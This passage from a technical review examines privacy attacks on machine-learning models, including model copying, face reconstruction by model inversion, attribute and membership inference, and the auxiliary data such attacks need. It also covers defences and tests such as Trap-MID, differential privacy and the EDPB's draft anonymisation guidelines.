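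The exact figures are harder to trust. The 85.2% for a generator trained from scratch conflicts with the 10 million queries that Truong and colleagues needed for similar accuracy, and with Rosenthal and colleagues' results at 250,000. It is also unclear how the search works when the target returns only its top class, since the top class alone doesn't show how evenly the probabilities are spread. Oliynyk and colleagues got 66% with simple prompts and 1,000 queries, although their attacker knew the class names and started from a clone trained on ImageNet.

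The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that data-free copying is no longer limited to images. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes these attacks as the technical basis for copying large models through many accounts at once. Someone copying a general chatbot can easily find realistic prompts, so the source of the surrogate data probably matters more for specialised models.

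### Reconstructing a face

Model inversion uses a trained model to reconstruct what its training data looked like. With a face-recognition model, the attacker chooses a person from the private training set and searches for an image that the model recognises as that person. A search over all possible images usually produces a meaningless pattern, like the fooling images described earlier.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, solve this by using public photographs to restrict the search to plausible faces. Their attacker has the target's parameters, so can calculate gradients exactly, unlike an attacker with black-box access. The attack has two stages.

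1. Train a generator on public photographs of other people, together with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real photographs from generated ones. The generator learns to turn a list of random numbers, z, into a face that the discriminator accepts as real.
2. Keep both networks fixed and adjust z to minimise −D(G(z)) − 100 · log C(G(z)). Here G(z) is the generated face, D is the discriminator's score for realism and C is the target's probability for the chosen person. Repeat from five random starting points and keep the face with the highest C.

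The generator and discriminator substitute for p(x), which hill climbing leaves out. Zhang and colleagues also train the generator to produce faces that get different responses from the target model, because identical responses could not guide the search.

The public photographs do not need to show the people whose images the attack reconstructs. In the main experiment, the private data were 30,000 CelebA photographs of 1,000 celebrities, and the public data were CelebA photographs of other celebrities. A separate classifier, which recognised the 1,000 people with 96% accuracy, judged whether each reconstruction showed the right person.

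### The prior and the target

The generator can produce realistic faces without the target model, so a realistic face is not evidence of a leak. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the attack with the target model alone, with the public faces alone, and with both. They also tested attackers who already had a damaged photograph of the person. The ranges cover three target models.

| Photograph the attacker already has | Target only | Public faces only | Both |
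| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 28–46% |
| Blurred | 0–1% | 6% | 43–51% |
| All identifying features hidden | 11% | 20% | 58–64% |
| Centre of the face hidden | 9–14% | 34% | 78–82% |

Without a photograph, the attack needs both the public faces and the target model. The public faces don't show what a particular private person looks like, so that information has to come from the target. But the search can't turn that information into a recognisable face without the generator.

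When only the centre of the face is hidden, public data contribute much more to the reconstruction. The mouth may still be visible, and a generator that has learned facial structure from public data can fill in the rest well enough to identify the person 34% of the time without the target model. Using the target model adds 44 to 48 percentage points, so reporting only the 82% would overstate its contribution.

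A reconstruction can also get details wrong even when the person is recognisable. Without a photograph to start from, the full attack got the person's gender right 74% of the time, compared with 51% for public faces alone. The figures for whether the person looked young were 70% and 61%. The generator probably fills in whatever the target does not determine, so an attacker can't tell from a sharp picture which details came from the private data.

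The same approach worked when the public data came from entirely different classes. Zhang and colleagues trained the generator on the digits 0 to 4 and used it to reconstruct 5 to 9. The separate classifier recognised 80% of the reconstructions, compared with 40% without a generator. For chest X-rays in seven disease categories, with public X-rays from other categories, it recognised 71% with the generator and 14% without. Guessing among seven categories would also give about 14%, so the attack got almost nothing useful from the target alone.

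### Fewer faces or different faces

Zhang and colleagues then reduced the number of people in the public data from 1,000 to 100. Next, they replaced the data with PubFig83, a separate collection of 13,600 photographs of 83 public figures.

| Target model | Same dataset, 1,000 people | Same dataset, 100 people | PubFig83 | PubFig83, aligned and cropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 78% | 72% | 48% | 67% |
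| LeNet | 81% | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| face.evoLVe | 77% | 70% | 56% | 70% |

Using 100 people from CelebA instead of 1,000 lowered performance by only six or seven percentage points, while switching to PubFig83 lowered it by 21 to 30. PubFig83 has fewer people, but that can't explain the larger drop, because reducing the number of people in CelebA had a much smaller effect.

Much of the problem was how the photographs were framed. Zhang and colleagues rotated the faces so that the eyes were level and cropped out the background, which reduced the loss to between 7 and 15 points. For the face.evoLVe model, the corrected photographs worked as well as photographs of 100 people from CelebA. The remaining loss on the other models may come from differences such as PubFig83 having more sunglasses.

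This suggests that an attacker should match the camera angle and cropping before trying to find more people. But the accuracies are very close to those in the test where the attacker already had a photograph with the centre hidden, so this experiment probably used the same setting. Reconstructing a face without any photograph depends more on the generator, so unsuitable public data might do more harm in that case.

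### Later inversion attacks

Later researchers tried to make better use of imperfect public data. Knowledge-enriched inversion trains the generator with the target's predictions for the public faces, so the generator learns the features the target relies on. It also searches for a range of faces for each person instead of a single one. Pseudo-label-guided inversion selects, for each private person, the public faces that the target scores highest as that person. It uses these faces to train a generator that can produce faces for one chosen person at a time.

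The Plug & Play attack uses a ready-made generator without changing it, so the attacker can reuse the generator against many targets and only has to adapt the search. To avoid images that exploit quirks of the target, the attacker checks whether the target still recognises a face after small changes such as cropping. *DiffMI* (2025) uses a diffusion model to attack face recognition, also without training a generator for the task.

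Using the target model to prepare the public data should help most when the public and private faces differ, because it favours features they share. But it also makes the public data's contribution harder to measure. A generator trained using the target's outputs already contains information from the target, so running it alone no longer shows what an attacker could do with only public data. A fair comparison would need a second generator trained without those outputs.

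In a different attack, attackers reconstruct training images from leaked gradients, the parameter updates that participants share when they train a model together. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) trains a network on public images to turn gradients into pictures, and compares this method with GIAS, which searches among images like those in the public dataset. In one test, the public data are a large, general collection of faces and the private data are a smaller, more specific one. GIAS needs the public and private data to be very similar. The new method depends less on this similarity because its network is designed to learn how the leaked model produces its gradients, a process that is the same whichever faces are used.

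An attacker can also combine the two attacks in this section. With only black-box access, they can copy the target first and then invert the copy, whose gradients they can calculate. *From Head to Tail* (2025) takes this approach, using surrogate models in place of the target and faces from ready-made generators.

It also finds that, with a given generator, some people in the private data are easier to attack than others, and that 2,500 generated faces can be enough to start identifying them. Presumably, the target model often classifies generated faces as these people. If so, changing the public data would change who is most exposed as well as how well the attack works on average. A test with one generator could then miss people who would be easy to reconstruct with another.

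## When does auxiliary data succeed without the model?

Good auxiliary data can sometimes reveal a secret without the target model, as when public photographs alone were enough to fill in the hidden centre of a face. This is especially common in attribute inference, where the attacker knows all of a person's record except one sensitive value and tries to infer that value using a model trained on the record. For example, the attacker might know a hospital patient's age, sex and operation, and want to know whether the patient has high blood pressure.

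Statisticians often use imputation, which means filling in a person's missing values by looking at similar people whose values they know. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) point out in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* that attribute inference has the same goal and differs only in using a model. An attack can therefore be right most of the time even if the model reveals nothing.

### A guess from a table

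Suppose a health survey reports how common high blood pressure is at each age. The attacker knows the ages of 1,000 patients whose records trained a hospital's model, and the survey describes these patients accurately. The attacker guesses that a patient has high blood pressure if most people that age do, and otherwise guesses that the patient does not.

| Age | Patients | With high blood pressure | Guess | Correct guesses |
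| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40 | 500 | 10% | No | 450 |
| 40–59 | 300 | 30% | No | 210 |
| 60 and over | 200 | 70% | Yes | 140 |

Guessing from the survey alone gives the right answer for 800 patients, or 80%. If an attack that also uses the model is right 82% of the time, the model has added at most two percentage points. It may have added less, because the attacker might guess better from the survey by also using its figures for men and women.

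Comparing the attack with a weaker baseline would make the model look worse. In this group, 28% of patients have high blood pressure, so guessing "no" for everyone would be right 72% of the time. The attack is ten percentage points more accurate than that guess, but eight of those points come from the survey.

The two-point gain is also a net figure. The model might correct 60 of the survey's wrong guesses and make 40 of its right ones wrong. It would then expose more people than the net gain reflects.

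### How much a black-box attack adds

The usual black-box attack tries each possible value of the missing attribute and checks which one gives the highest model confidence for the person's true class, which the attacker is assumed to know. If the hospital's model predicts long stays and has learned to associate them with high blood pressure, its confidence in a patient's long stay will be higher when the attacker enters "yes" for high blood pressure.

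Jayaraman and Evans combined this with imputation by multiplying the two probabilities. Suppose the model gives the patient's true class a probability of 0.6 with "yes" and 0.5 with "no", while the survey gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.7. The products are 0.18 for "yes" and 0.35 for "no", so the attacker answers "no", even though the model alone favors "yes".

The experiments used two datasets. Texas-100X has 925,128 hospital records, and the target model predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 has about 1.7 million records of US residents, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000 a year. Both models were neural networks trained on 50,000 records. The table shows how often each method correctly inferred the hidden attribute.

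| Hidden attribute | Always the most common value | Imputation | Model only | Model and imputation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, census | 52% | 59% | 63% | 64% |
| Race, census | 78% | 82% | 6% | 83% |
| Gender, hospital | 62% | 66% | 62% | 68% |
| Ethnicity, hospital | 72% | 72% | 64% | 74% |

Adding the model to imputation improved accuracy by one to five points. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the black-box attacks pose no significant risk beyond imputation in these settings.

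The five points for gender in the census data are harder to dismiss, but they may not all come from the model. The attack uses the person's true income class, whereas imputation, as Jayaraman and Evans define it, uses only the person's other attributes. Knowing someone's income would probably help an attacker guess their gender even without the model.

### When the attacker has few records

Jayaraman and Evans tested whether an attacker could pick out some people with confidence. They gave the attacker 10,000 training records and asked for the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic, in the hospital data, or Asian, in the census data. Random picks would be right about 28% of the time in the hospital data and 6% in the census data, because those are the shares of Hispanic and Asian people in the records.

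They also introduced a white-box attack, for an attacker who can see inside the network. The attacker takes auxiliary records with known ethnicity, sets every ethnicity to Hispanic and runs the records through the model. The attacker then finds the ten neurons (internal units of the network) whose activity best separates the patients who are actually Hispanic from the rest. To test a patient, the attacker fills in "Hispanic" and measures the activity of those ten neurons.

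The table shows the share of the 100 picks that were correct. In the last two columns, a small decision tree combines the evidence from the model with imputation. The "skewed" records came from the 266 hospitals with the fewest patients or from the least populated census areas.

| Attacker's records | Imputation | With black-box access | With white-box access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital, 5,000 matching | 62% | 60% | 64% |
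| Hospital, 500 matching | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| Hospital, 50 matching | 24% | 33% | 50% |
| Hospital, 5,000 skewed | 44% | 48% | 50% |
| Census, 5,000 matching | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Census, 500 matching | 25% | 27% | 85% |
| Census, 50 matching | 55% | 60% | 73% |
| Census, 50 skewed | 42% | 63% | 78% |

When the attacker had 5,000 matching records, access to the model made no clear difference. With 50, white-box access roughly doubled the score on the hospital data. The network had learned from 50,000 records which attributes tend to go together, so the attacker probably needed only enough examples to find the useful neurons. Black-box access also helped some attackers who had little data, but most of those gains were within the margin of error.

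The model contributed less than the census result with 500 records suggests. Imputation scored only 25% with 500 records, compared with 55% with 50, so the method was evidently working badly. A tester could get a better baseline by discarding 450 of the records. White-box access added about 30 points over that baseline, compared with about 60 over the 500-record baseline.

Even with 5,000 matching records, access to the model exposed some people whom imputation missed. In an average run, the white-box attack flagged, with very high confidence, about 76 hospital patients whom imputation had rated unlikely to be Hispanic. About 39 of them (51%) were Hispanic, compared with 28% of the whole group, but an attacker who named all 76 would still be wrong about half the time.

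### When the attacker's data are skewed

*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* objects to using imputation from matching data as a baseline for attacks, because an outsider is unlikely to have such data. In its experiments on the Adult census dataset, the task was to infer whether people were married or single. Imputation from matching data was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 70.0% and 70.6% for two black-box attacks that need no auxiliary data.

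The researchers then changed the balance between married and single people in the auxiliary data. One of the two groups made up 52% of the training data, and they reduced its share of the auxiliary data in steps from 50% to 10%. At 20% and below, imputation did worse than both attacks on the model, even with 5,000 records. It did better only when the share was close to that in the training data.

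An attacker who knows the true share can easily correct this kind of skew. Suppose imputation from the 10% dataset gives someone a 25% chance of having that value, or odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying the odds by (0.52/0.48)/(0.10/0.90), or 9.75, gives 3.25 to 1, a probability of about 76%, so the attacker's guess changes. Anyone can look up what share of adults are married, so an imputation attack that omits this correction, as the tested one apparently did, is a weak baseline.

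The scoring may also explain why skewed data did little harm in Jayaraman and Evans's census test, where imputation from 5,000 records scored 90% with skewed data and 91% with matching data. A wrong overall share changes everyone's odds by the same factor, which lowers accuracy by moving many people across the 50% threshold but doesn't change who is in the top 100.

Patterns that differ between groups are harder to correct. In the Adult data, the correlation between marital status and income varied widely by occupation. The researchers gave the imputation attacker data in which this correlation was −0.44 in every occupation, about the same as the overall figure. In three of the five occupations with the strongest correlations, the attacks on the model beat imputation. In two of those three, imputation would have done about as well as the attacks if its data had matched the occupation.

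An attacker can also use the model to find the most exposed groups. They query each record with both values of the hidden attribute and compare how the model's confidence responds in the two income classes. A larger difference between the classes indicates a stronger correlation in that group's training data. The table shows the attacker's accuracy when guessing for everyone and when guessing only for the groups that seem easiest. The imputation attackers chose their groups using their own auxiliary data.

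| People attacked | Better attack on the model | Imputation, matching data | Imputation, different data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, everyone | 70.6% | 74.5% | 65.1% |
| Adult, about 10% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 65.2% |
| Census19, everyone | 62.6% | 65.4% | 63.0% |
| Census19, about 5% | 73.8% | 66.9% | 64.3% |

On Adult, the targeted attack on the model beat imputation from different data by more than 16 points, but had almost no lead over imputation from matching data. On Census19, it beat both. However, the researchers had resampled Census19 so that the correlation ranged from 0 in one state to −0.50 in another. The result shows that an attacker can exploit such differences, but it doesn't show that they are common in real datasets.

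### Population facts or a leak?

Researchers disagree about whether inferences like these violate privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues write in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that inference from population patterns "is not a privacy compromise, it is science." An attacker who learns from a model that high blood pressure is common among older people can guess that a 70-year-old has it, even if that person was never in the training data.

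Jayaraman and Evans accept that releasing a model adds no risk when everyone already knows the population pattern. But the pattern often isn't public, and then the model lets an attacker infer things they otherwise couldn't. The person harmed has no reason to care whether the model learned the pattern from their record or from other people's, and can't protect themselves by withholding their own.

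Comparing the attack with imputation shows how much this attacker learns from the model. Comparing the attack's success on members and non-members shows how much including a person's record in the training set helps the attack. If imputation is right 60% of the time and an attack on the model is right 82% of the time for members and non-members alike, access to the model adds 22 percentage points, but being in the training set does not make a person more exposed.

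The white-box results look much like that example. When Jayaraman and Evans removed the roughly 39 exposed hospital patients and retrained the model, about 23 of them were still exposed. With differentially private training, the attack's precision was 49% on members and 48% on non-members. So the attack mostly uses population patterns, but an attacker with only 50 records still learns a lot from those patterns.

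*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* also supports the view that models reveal patterns a realistic attacker wouldn't know, especially about particular groups. It is weaker evidence that models memorise individuals, because an attack can outperform imputation from unsuitable data solely through better knowledge of the population.

Some releases do expose the people whose data went into them. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, attacked synthetic versions of the Adult data to infer people's income class, and measured success with a score that gives more weight to rare values. With Synthpop, the attacks scored 73.7 on people in the training data and 72.1 on others. With TabDDPM, a diffusion model, they scored 86.4 and 72.9. TabDDPM therefore exposed the people in its training data considerably more than Synthpop did, though the two exposed others about equally.

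An attack's apparent success depends on what it is compared with. An older attack on a model for choosing doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, inferred patients' genetic markers up to 22% better than guessing from how common each marker was. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, note that the improvement was only 3% over the same attack on patients outside the training set. They conclude that the original researchers were wrong to call the model vulnerable. But the smaller figure measures only the effect of being in the training set. An attacker who knew little about warfarin patients might still have learned something useful from the model.

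### Finding the best guess without the model

To measure what a model adds, a tester should compare the attack with the best guess an attacker could make from the same auxiliary data without the model. A weaker baseline makes the model look more revealing than it is. In an example from Francis and Wagner, an attacker infers that construction workers are men and is right 98% of the time. The attack looks serious against a baseline that ignores occupation and is right 50% of the time, but anyone who knows that 98% of construction workers are men could do as well without the model.

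The US Census Bureau ran into this problem when it tested an attack on its published 2010 tables. The attack inferred race or ethnicity for 85% of people with 75% precision. Francis showed in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) that guessing the majority group in each census block covered 98% of people with the same precision. According to Francis and Wagner, the Bureau excluded people in their block's majority from a revised analysis and found 95% precision for 0.3% of the population. The better baseline left far fewer people plausibly at risk.

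A tester can build the comparison into the attack. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) trains two simple classifiers, one on synthetic data and one on separate auxiliary data, to fill in a missing attribute from the five most similar records. The attacker never sees the auxiliary data, which are used only to show how much of the attack's success comes from ordinary imputation.

Membership inference evaluations also need a baseline that doesn't use the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that simple tests could reliably separate members from non-members in several evaluation datasets without using the model, because the two groups came from noticeably different distributions. On such a dataset, a high attack score is not evidence that the model leaks anything.

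Testers also have to decide how to express the gain. Francis and Wagner prefer to divide it by the room for improvement,

relative gain = (attack − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

In the blood-pressure example, the relative gain is (0.82 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or 10%. Rises from 10% to 30% and from 75% to 95% are both 20 points, but the relative gains are 22% and 80%. Francis and Wagner consider the second case much worse because it leaves the attacker with little doubt. The measure is very sensitive when the baseline is close to 100%, so small measurement errors can look like large leaks.

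### Better data, smaller contribution

Richer auxiliary data can make an attack stronger while reducing what the model adds. In the hospital test, increasing the attacker's data from 50 matching records to 5,000 raised the white-box score from 50% to 64%. But the best score without the model rose from 28% (random picks) to 62% (imputation), so the model's contribution fell from 22 percentage points to 2. A tester who gave the attacker 5,000 records and reported only the 64% score would mostly be measuring the quality of those records.

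Knowing more about each person can have the same effect. When Golob and colleagues increased the number of known attributes from three to six, the average score of one attack on synthetic Adult data rose from 12.5 to 28.0, while random guessing scored 11.5. Going from six attributes to ten added only 2.7 points. The same attributes would help an attacker who imputed the answers from an ordinary census sample, so the increase doesn't show that the synthetic data had become more revealing.

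With suitable auxiliary data, an attacker can succeed without access to a target model. In *Taipan*, Song and Palanisamy (2026) infer several sensitive attributes at once for people in a published network, such as a social network, after the publisher has removed those attributes. They train the attack on another network where the attributes are known, then adapt it to the target network using its most confident guesses as provisional labels. The attack relies on connected people tending to share attributes, and Song and Palanisamy report strong results even when the two networks come from different distributions. Because the attacker doesn't query a model, query limits and anomaly detection can't stop the attack.

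## What should a privacy test or a defence assume about the attacker's data?

A hospital can check a model for leaks by attacking it before release, but the testers have to decide what data the simulated attacker gets. They could use patient records that the hospital kept out of the training set, which come from the same population as the training data. Few outsiders have data this good, so the test may exaggerate the danger. If the testers use poorer data and the attack fails, an attacker with better data might still succeed.

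### The case for a well-informed attacker

Even tests with matching data may understate the risk, as Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, argue. They analyse a simple release, the averages of many attributes over n people plus some random noise. Let ρ be the size of the noise relative to the variation between people. An attacker who learns about the population only from sample records may need on the order of

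n + n²ρ²

records to do about as well as one who knows the population exactly. With 1,000 people and ρ = 0.5, that is about 251,000 records.

The attacker needs most of these records to learn how the attributes vary together. An attacker who already knows this, but not the population averages, may need only about 1/ρ² records, or 4 in this example (ignoring constant factors).

Existing attacks with shadow models typically use about as many auxiliary records as the target's training set contains, or twice as many. These records serve mainly to set how high a score should count as "member", and adding more would not improve that much. Haghifam and colleagues warn that an attack that used knowledge of the population to compute the score itself might find members that current audits miss. Their proof covers averages, not neural networks, so it doesn't show that any particular audit was wrong.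 It also implies that the stronger attack could require far more data than most outsiders have.

Future attacks may also need less data. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) derives its thresholds mathematically instead of estimating them from held-out records, and still keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level. A privacy test that relies on attackers lacking held-out records could soon be out of date.

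### The case for a realistic attacker

*Synthetic is all you need* argues the opposite. Anyone can find general collections of images, but medical and financial datasets are scarce and often specific to a region or a disease. Guépin and colleagues add that the feasibility of an attack matters legally. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, anyone deciding whether data are anonymous should consider the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. Factors in that judgement include cost, time, available technology and technological developments, according to the text VeraSafe reproduces in *Recital 26 Not applicable to anonymous data*.

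The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, explains how to apply this standard in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft covers AI models, synthetic data and membership inference. In one example, someone learns that Alex is a member of a rowing club by working out that Alex's record was in the club's dataset.

The draft partly supports realistic assumptions. An assessor should consider how likely an attacker is to obtain additional information, and how much time and money that would take. The EDPB thinks running most known attacks is already cheap enough that the main obstacle may be getting the additional data, which it expects AI to make easier too.

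But a realistic attacker may still be well informed. The EDPB's list of possible attackers includes rogue employees, unethical companies, criminals and intelligence agencies. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) describes the draft, which was open for comment until 30 October 2026, as recipient-specific, meaning that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Public medical records may be scarce, but other hospitals have plenty of records. If a hospital releases its model to everyone, a realistic test has to include an attacker with another hospital's records.

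Stolen data are a harder case. Stalla-Bourdillon's *Deja vu in data protection* quotes a recital proposed by the European Commission, which echoes the EU court's view that a means of identifying someone is not reasonably likely to be used if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. The EDPB accepts this as a starting point, but makes an exception where evidence shows that the relevant people would ignore the law. An owner therefore can't dismiss an attack that uses records from a data breach just because using them would be illegal.

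### Testing both

The EDPB's draft describes two ways to assess anonymity. The contextual approach is based on what each relevant party could do with the means available to it. The simplified approach ignores differences between the parties, so it may treat data as personal when no actual recipient could identify anyone. The draft suggests an owner can start with the simplified approach and switch to the contextual one if the owner finds a possible attack.

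The same order makes sense for testing models. The tester first gives the attacker matching records. If the attack succeeds, the tester repeats it with data that actual recipients could get, and reports both results. For the synthetic census tables discussed earlier, that would mean reporting 77.1% accuracy with real records and 62.8% with only the released table. A large gap means people's privacy partly depends on similar data staying scarce. The EDPB recommends safety margins because one leak could make such data available.

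*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* offers useful terms for the two results. "Vulnerability" is a property of the data, whereas "risk" also depends on circumstances such as how likely an attack is. Thirteen experts rated 11 recommendations for the framework and agreed on 10. None of the recommendations fixes how much reference data an attacker should have, but several affect the design of a test:

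- The owner should decide which attributes an attacker could use to recognise a person.
- Testers should evaluate membership inference only if it would reveal something new about people from the same population as the training data. If every candidate is already known to have a disease, for example, membership in a study of that disease may reveal little.
- For attribute inference, testers should compare the result with a baseline for non-members. They should call a result unacceptable only if both the absolute score and the gain over the baseline are too high.
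- Testers should include all records and not just a preselected group of vulnerable ones.

The experts were uncertain about the remaining recommendation, a threshold of 0.2 for how much better than guessing a membership attack may do.

Reporting only an average over all tested records can hide serious leaks. Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset is anonymous only if everyone in it has adequate protection, and one successful identification is enough to show a problem. But the attacker must be able to tell which guess is right. In the draft's example, someone infers many salaries but gets only one right and can't tell which, so the attack doesn't count as effective. Testers therefore have good reason to report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, along with results for the most exposed people.

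### When the auditor cannot hold the data

An outside auditor may have worse data than the attacker. In the earlier example of checking whether a company trained a model on child sexual abuse material, only law enforcement may have even a few images to test with, according to *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*. Auditors of models trained on medical or proprietary records may face similar restrictions.

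The experiments described earlier showed that shadow models fail when a whole class is missing, so a negative result from such an audit is weak evidence that the company is innocent. A positive result also needs care, because the auditor has to set the false-positive rate using other kinds of images, and the actual rate for the prohibited ones could be higher. The company could set aside suitable records for a test if it has them lawfully, but the auditor would then depend on the company being audited.

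### Limiting what queries reveal

A defence can interfere with the attacker's search for data, the final membership test, or both. Shokri and colleagues tested several changes on neural networks they had trained on the shopper and hospital data. In the table, "attack" means the attack's balanced accuracy, and "model" means the target model's accuracy on new records.

| Change | Shoppers: model | Shoppers: attack | Hospital: model | Hospital: attack |
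| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Only the top three probabilities | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Only the top probability | 66% | 89% | 55% | 82% |
| Only the top class, no probability | 66% | 66% | 55% | 73% |
| Rounding to three decimals | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 66% | 89% | 55% | 81% |
| Flatter probabilities, temperature 5 | 66% | 88% | 55% | 79% |
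| Flatter probabilities, temperature 20 | 66% | 84% | 55% | 76% |
| Moderate penalty on large parameters | 72% | 77% | 56% | 66% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 63% | 53% | 35% | 52% |

Returning only the top class weakens the final test more than any other output restriction. On the shopper data, the attack's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 66% of non-members as members, the same share that the model classified correctly. The attack was apparently just answering "member" whenever the model was right. On the hospital data, it flagged about 46% of non-members, fewer than the 55% that the model classified correctly, so the labels probably gave it some further information. Shokri and colleagues point out that when the model is wrong, it assigns members and non-members to different classes.

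Even mild restrictions on the model's output can hinder an attacker who has to synthesise records. Returning only the top three probabilities doesn't affect the final test. But if there are 100 styles, a given style is in the top three for only 3% of random records on average, so a search for that style usually starts with no signal. The attacker can instead search for whichever style the model ranks first, but may then collect few records of the styles that rarely rank first. Rounding the probabilities or returning only the label hides the small improvements that the search needs.

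An attacker can sometimes undo the flattening of the probabilities. The service divides the model's raw scores by a temperature t before converting them to probabilities. If it returns precise values, an attacker who knows or guesses t can recover the original probabilities by raising each returned one to the power t and rescaling. The attack's accuracy probably fell in the experiment because the attack models had to learn from much smaller differences.

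Query limits mainly affect attackers who need to query the target model to make their data. With a limit of 10,000 queries per customer, one account could synthesise about 64 shopper records at 156 queries each, so all 30,000 records would take about 470 accounts. An attacker with suitable public data could test 10,000 people under the same limit, using one query each. Creţu and colleagues found that limits on queries or precision do not stop the correlation attack described earlier.

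The owner can also reject unusual inputs. If shoppers typically buy 60 of the 600 products, blocking baskets with more than 200 would stop nearly every search that starts from a basket chosen by coin flips, because such a basket contains about 300 products. An attacker who notices the limit could start with smaller baskets. An attacker with public data sends only the real record under test, which isn't unusual.

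A moderate penalty on large parameters reduces the gap between members and non-members, so it helps wherever the attacker's data come from. In these experiments it also made the models slightly more accurate. A strong penalty almost stopped the attack on the hospital model, but it reduced the model's accuracy from 55% to 35%. Shokri and colleagues argue that commercial services should consider leakage when they choose a model for a customer and warn customers about overfitting.

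### Withholding statistics

If a model's owner publishes no statistics about the training data, attackers will find it harder to sample artificial records, but outsiders can't check whether the data suit their needs. A doctor, for example, may want to know how many of the patients in a model's training data were over 80. The law may also require the owner to publish a summary of the training data.

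Withholding figures also achieves little if a statistics office or market researcher publishes similar ones for the whole population. Withholding makes more sense for detailed tables about small groups in the training data, because those can reveal members directly. For the shopper model, publishing the average basket size would probably do little harm, but publishing purchase rates for a style with only 30 customers could help an attacker considerably.

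### Public data and a face-recognition defence

A data owner can't remove public data that somebody else controls, and these data can be very close to the private records. In Chatzitheodorou's example, a hospital can refuse to share a genetic dataset with patients' relatives, but someone else may still use the relatives' genetic information to identify a patient.

A defence should therefore work against attackers with good public data. *Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) tested such a defence against model inversion on face-recognition models. During training, the defence chooses a faint pattern for each person, called a trigger, and blends it into randomly chosen photographs at 2% strength. The model learns to recognise any photograph with the trigger as that person. An attacker searching for an image that the model recognises as that person then tends to find the trigger instead of the face,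 because the trigger is easier to find. The defence reduced the model's accuracy from 86% to 81% and increased training time from 15 to 75 minutes.

The attacker in the table can see the target's parameters and uses the pseudo-label-guided attack described earlier. The public photographs come either from CelebA, like the private ones, or from FFHQ, a separate collection of faces. Each score is the share of reconstructions in which another classifier recognised the right person.

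| Defence | CelebA photographs | FFHQ photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96% | 89% |
| MID (limits what outputs reveal about inputs) | 93% | 66% |
| BiDO (limits what internal layers reveal about inputs) | 89% | 64% |
| NegLS (makes the model overconfident) | 89% | 78% |
| Trap-MID | 6% | 1% |
| Trap-MID, attacker knows that triggers exist | 74% | 22% |
| Trap-MID, attacker knows the model's response to them | 70% | 31% |

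A tester who used only FFHQ would think that MID and BiDO prevented a substantial share of the reconstructions, but these defences hardly helped when the attacker had photographs from CelebA. This is strong evidence for including matching data in a test, even if most attackers don't have any.

Trap-MID appears to work very well with public photographs from either CelebA or FFHQ until the attacker learns about the triggers. The attacker can then average the model's internal responses to the public faces that the model assigns to each person, and look for a reconstruction that produces a similar response. This avoids most of the triggers with CelebA, but the FFHQ faces are less useful for this comparison, and the triggers still mislead the attack most of the time.

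Other attacks avoid triggers without looking for them. LOMMA trains copies of the target on its outputs and uses the copies in the search. Their training data doesn't include the target's responses to triggers, so the copies are less likely to lead the attacker to one. The stronger of two LOMMA attacks with CelebA photographs succeeded 61% of the time against Trap-MID, compared with 79% against an unprotected model.

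### A limit that holds for any auxiliary data

Differential privacy limits membership inference without any assumption about how much the attacker knows about the population. Its general form adds a small allowance, δ, to the e^ε limit described earlier. For every attack, this means that

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

To see why, suppose the tested record and the attacker's data are fixed. For each model that training could produce, the attack then answers either "member" or "non-member". The true-positive rate is the probability that training with the record produces a model for which the answer is "member". The false-positive rate is the same probability for training without the record. Differential privacy limits how far apart these two probabilities can be. Better data can help the attacker choose which models get the answer "member", but the limit applies to every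 possible choice.

The attacker's data must not depend on whether the record was in the training set. If a hospital trains a model with differential privacy but also publishes exact tables about the same patients, the model's guarantee doesn't cover what an attacker learns from the tables.

The table shows the limits for δ = 0. The last column assumes that 1% of the candidates are members.

| ε | Most members an attack can find at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Highest possible precision |
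| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 97% |

At ε = 1, an attacker with perfect knowledge of the population would find at most 0.27% of members at this false-positive rate. At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out very little, although actual attacks may find far fewer members than it allows. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* reports agreement among experts that ε is not an adequate measure of vulnerability unless it is close to 0, and that owners should still run the usual tests. Shokri and colleagues warn that a small ε may significantly reduce a model's accuracy.

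The limit also gives testers a way to find faulty software. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes how an audit can turn an attack's success into a lower bound on ε. Rearranging the inequality gives

ε ≥ ln[(true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate].

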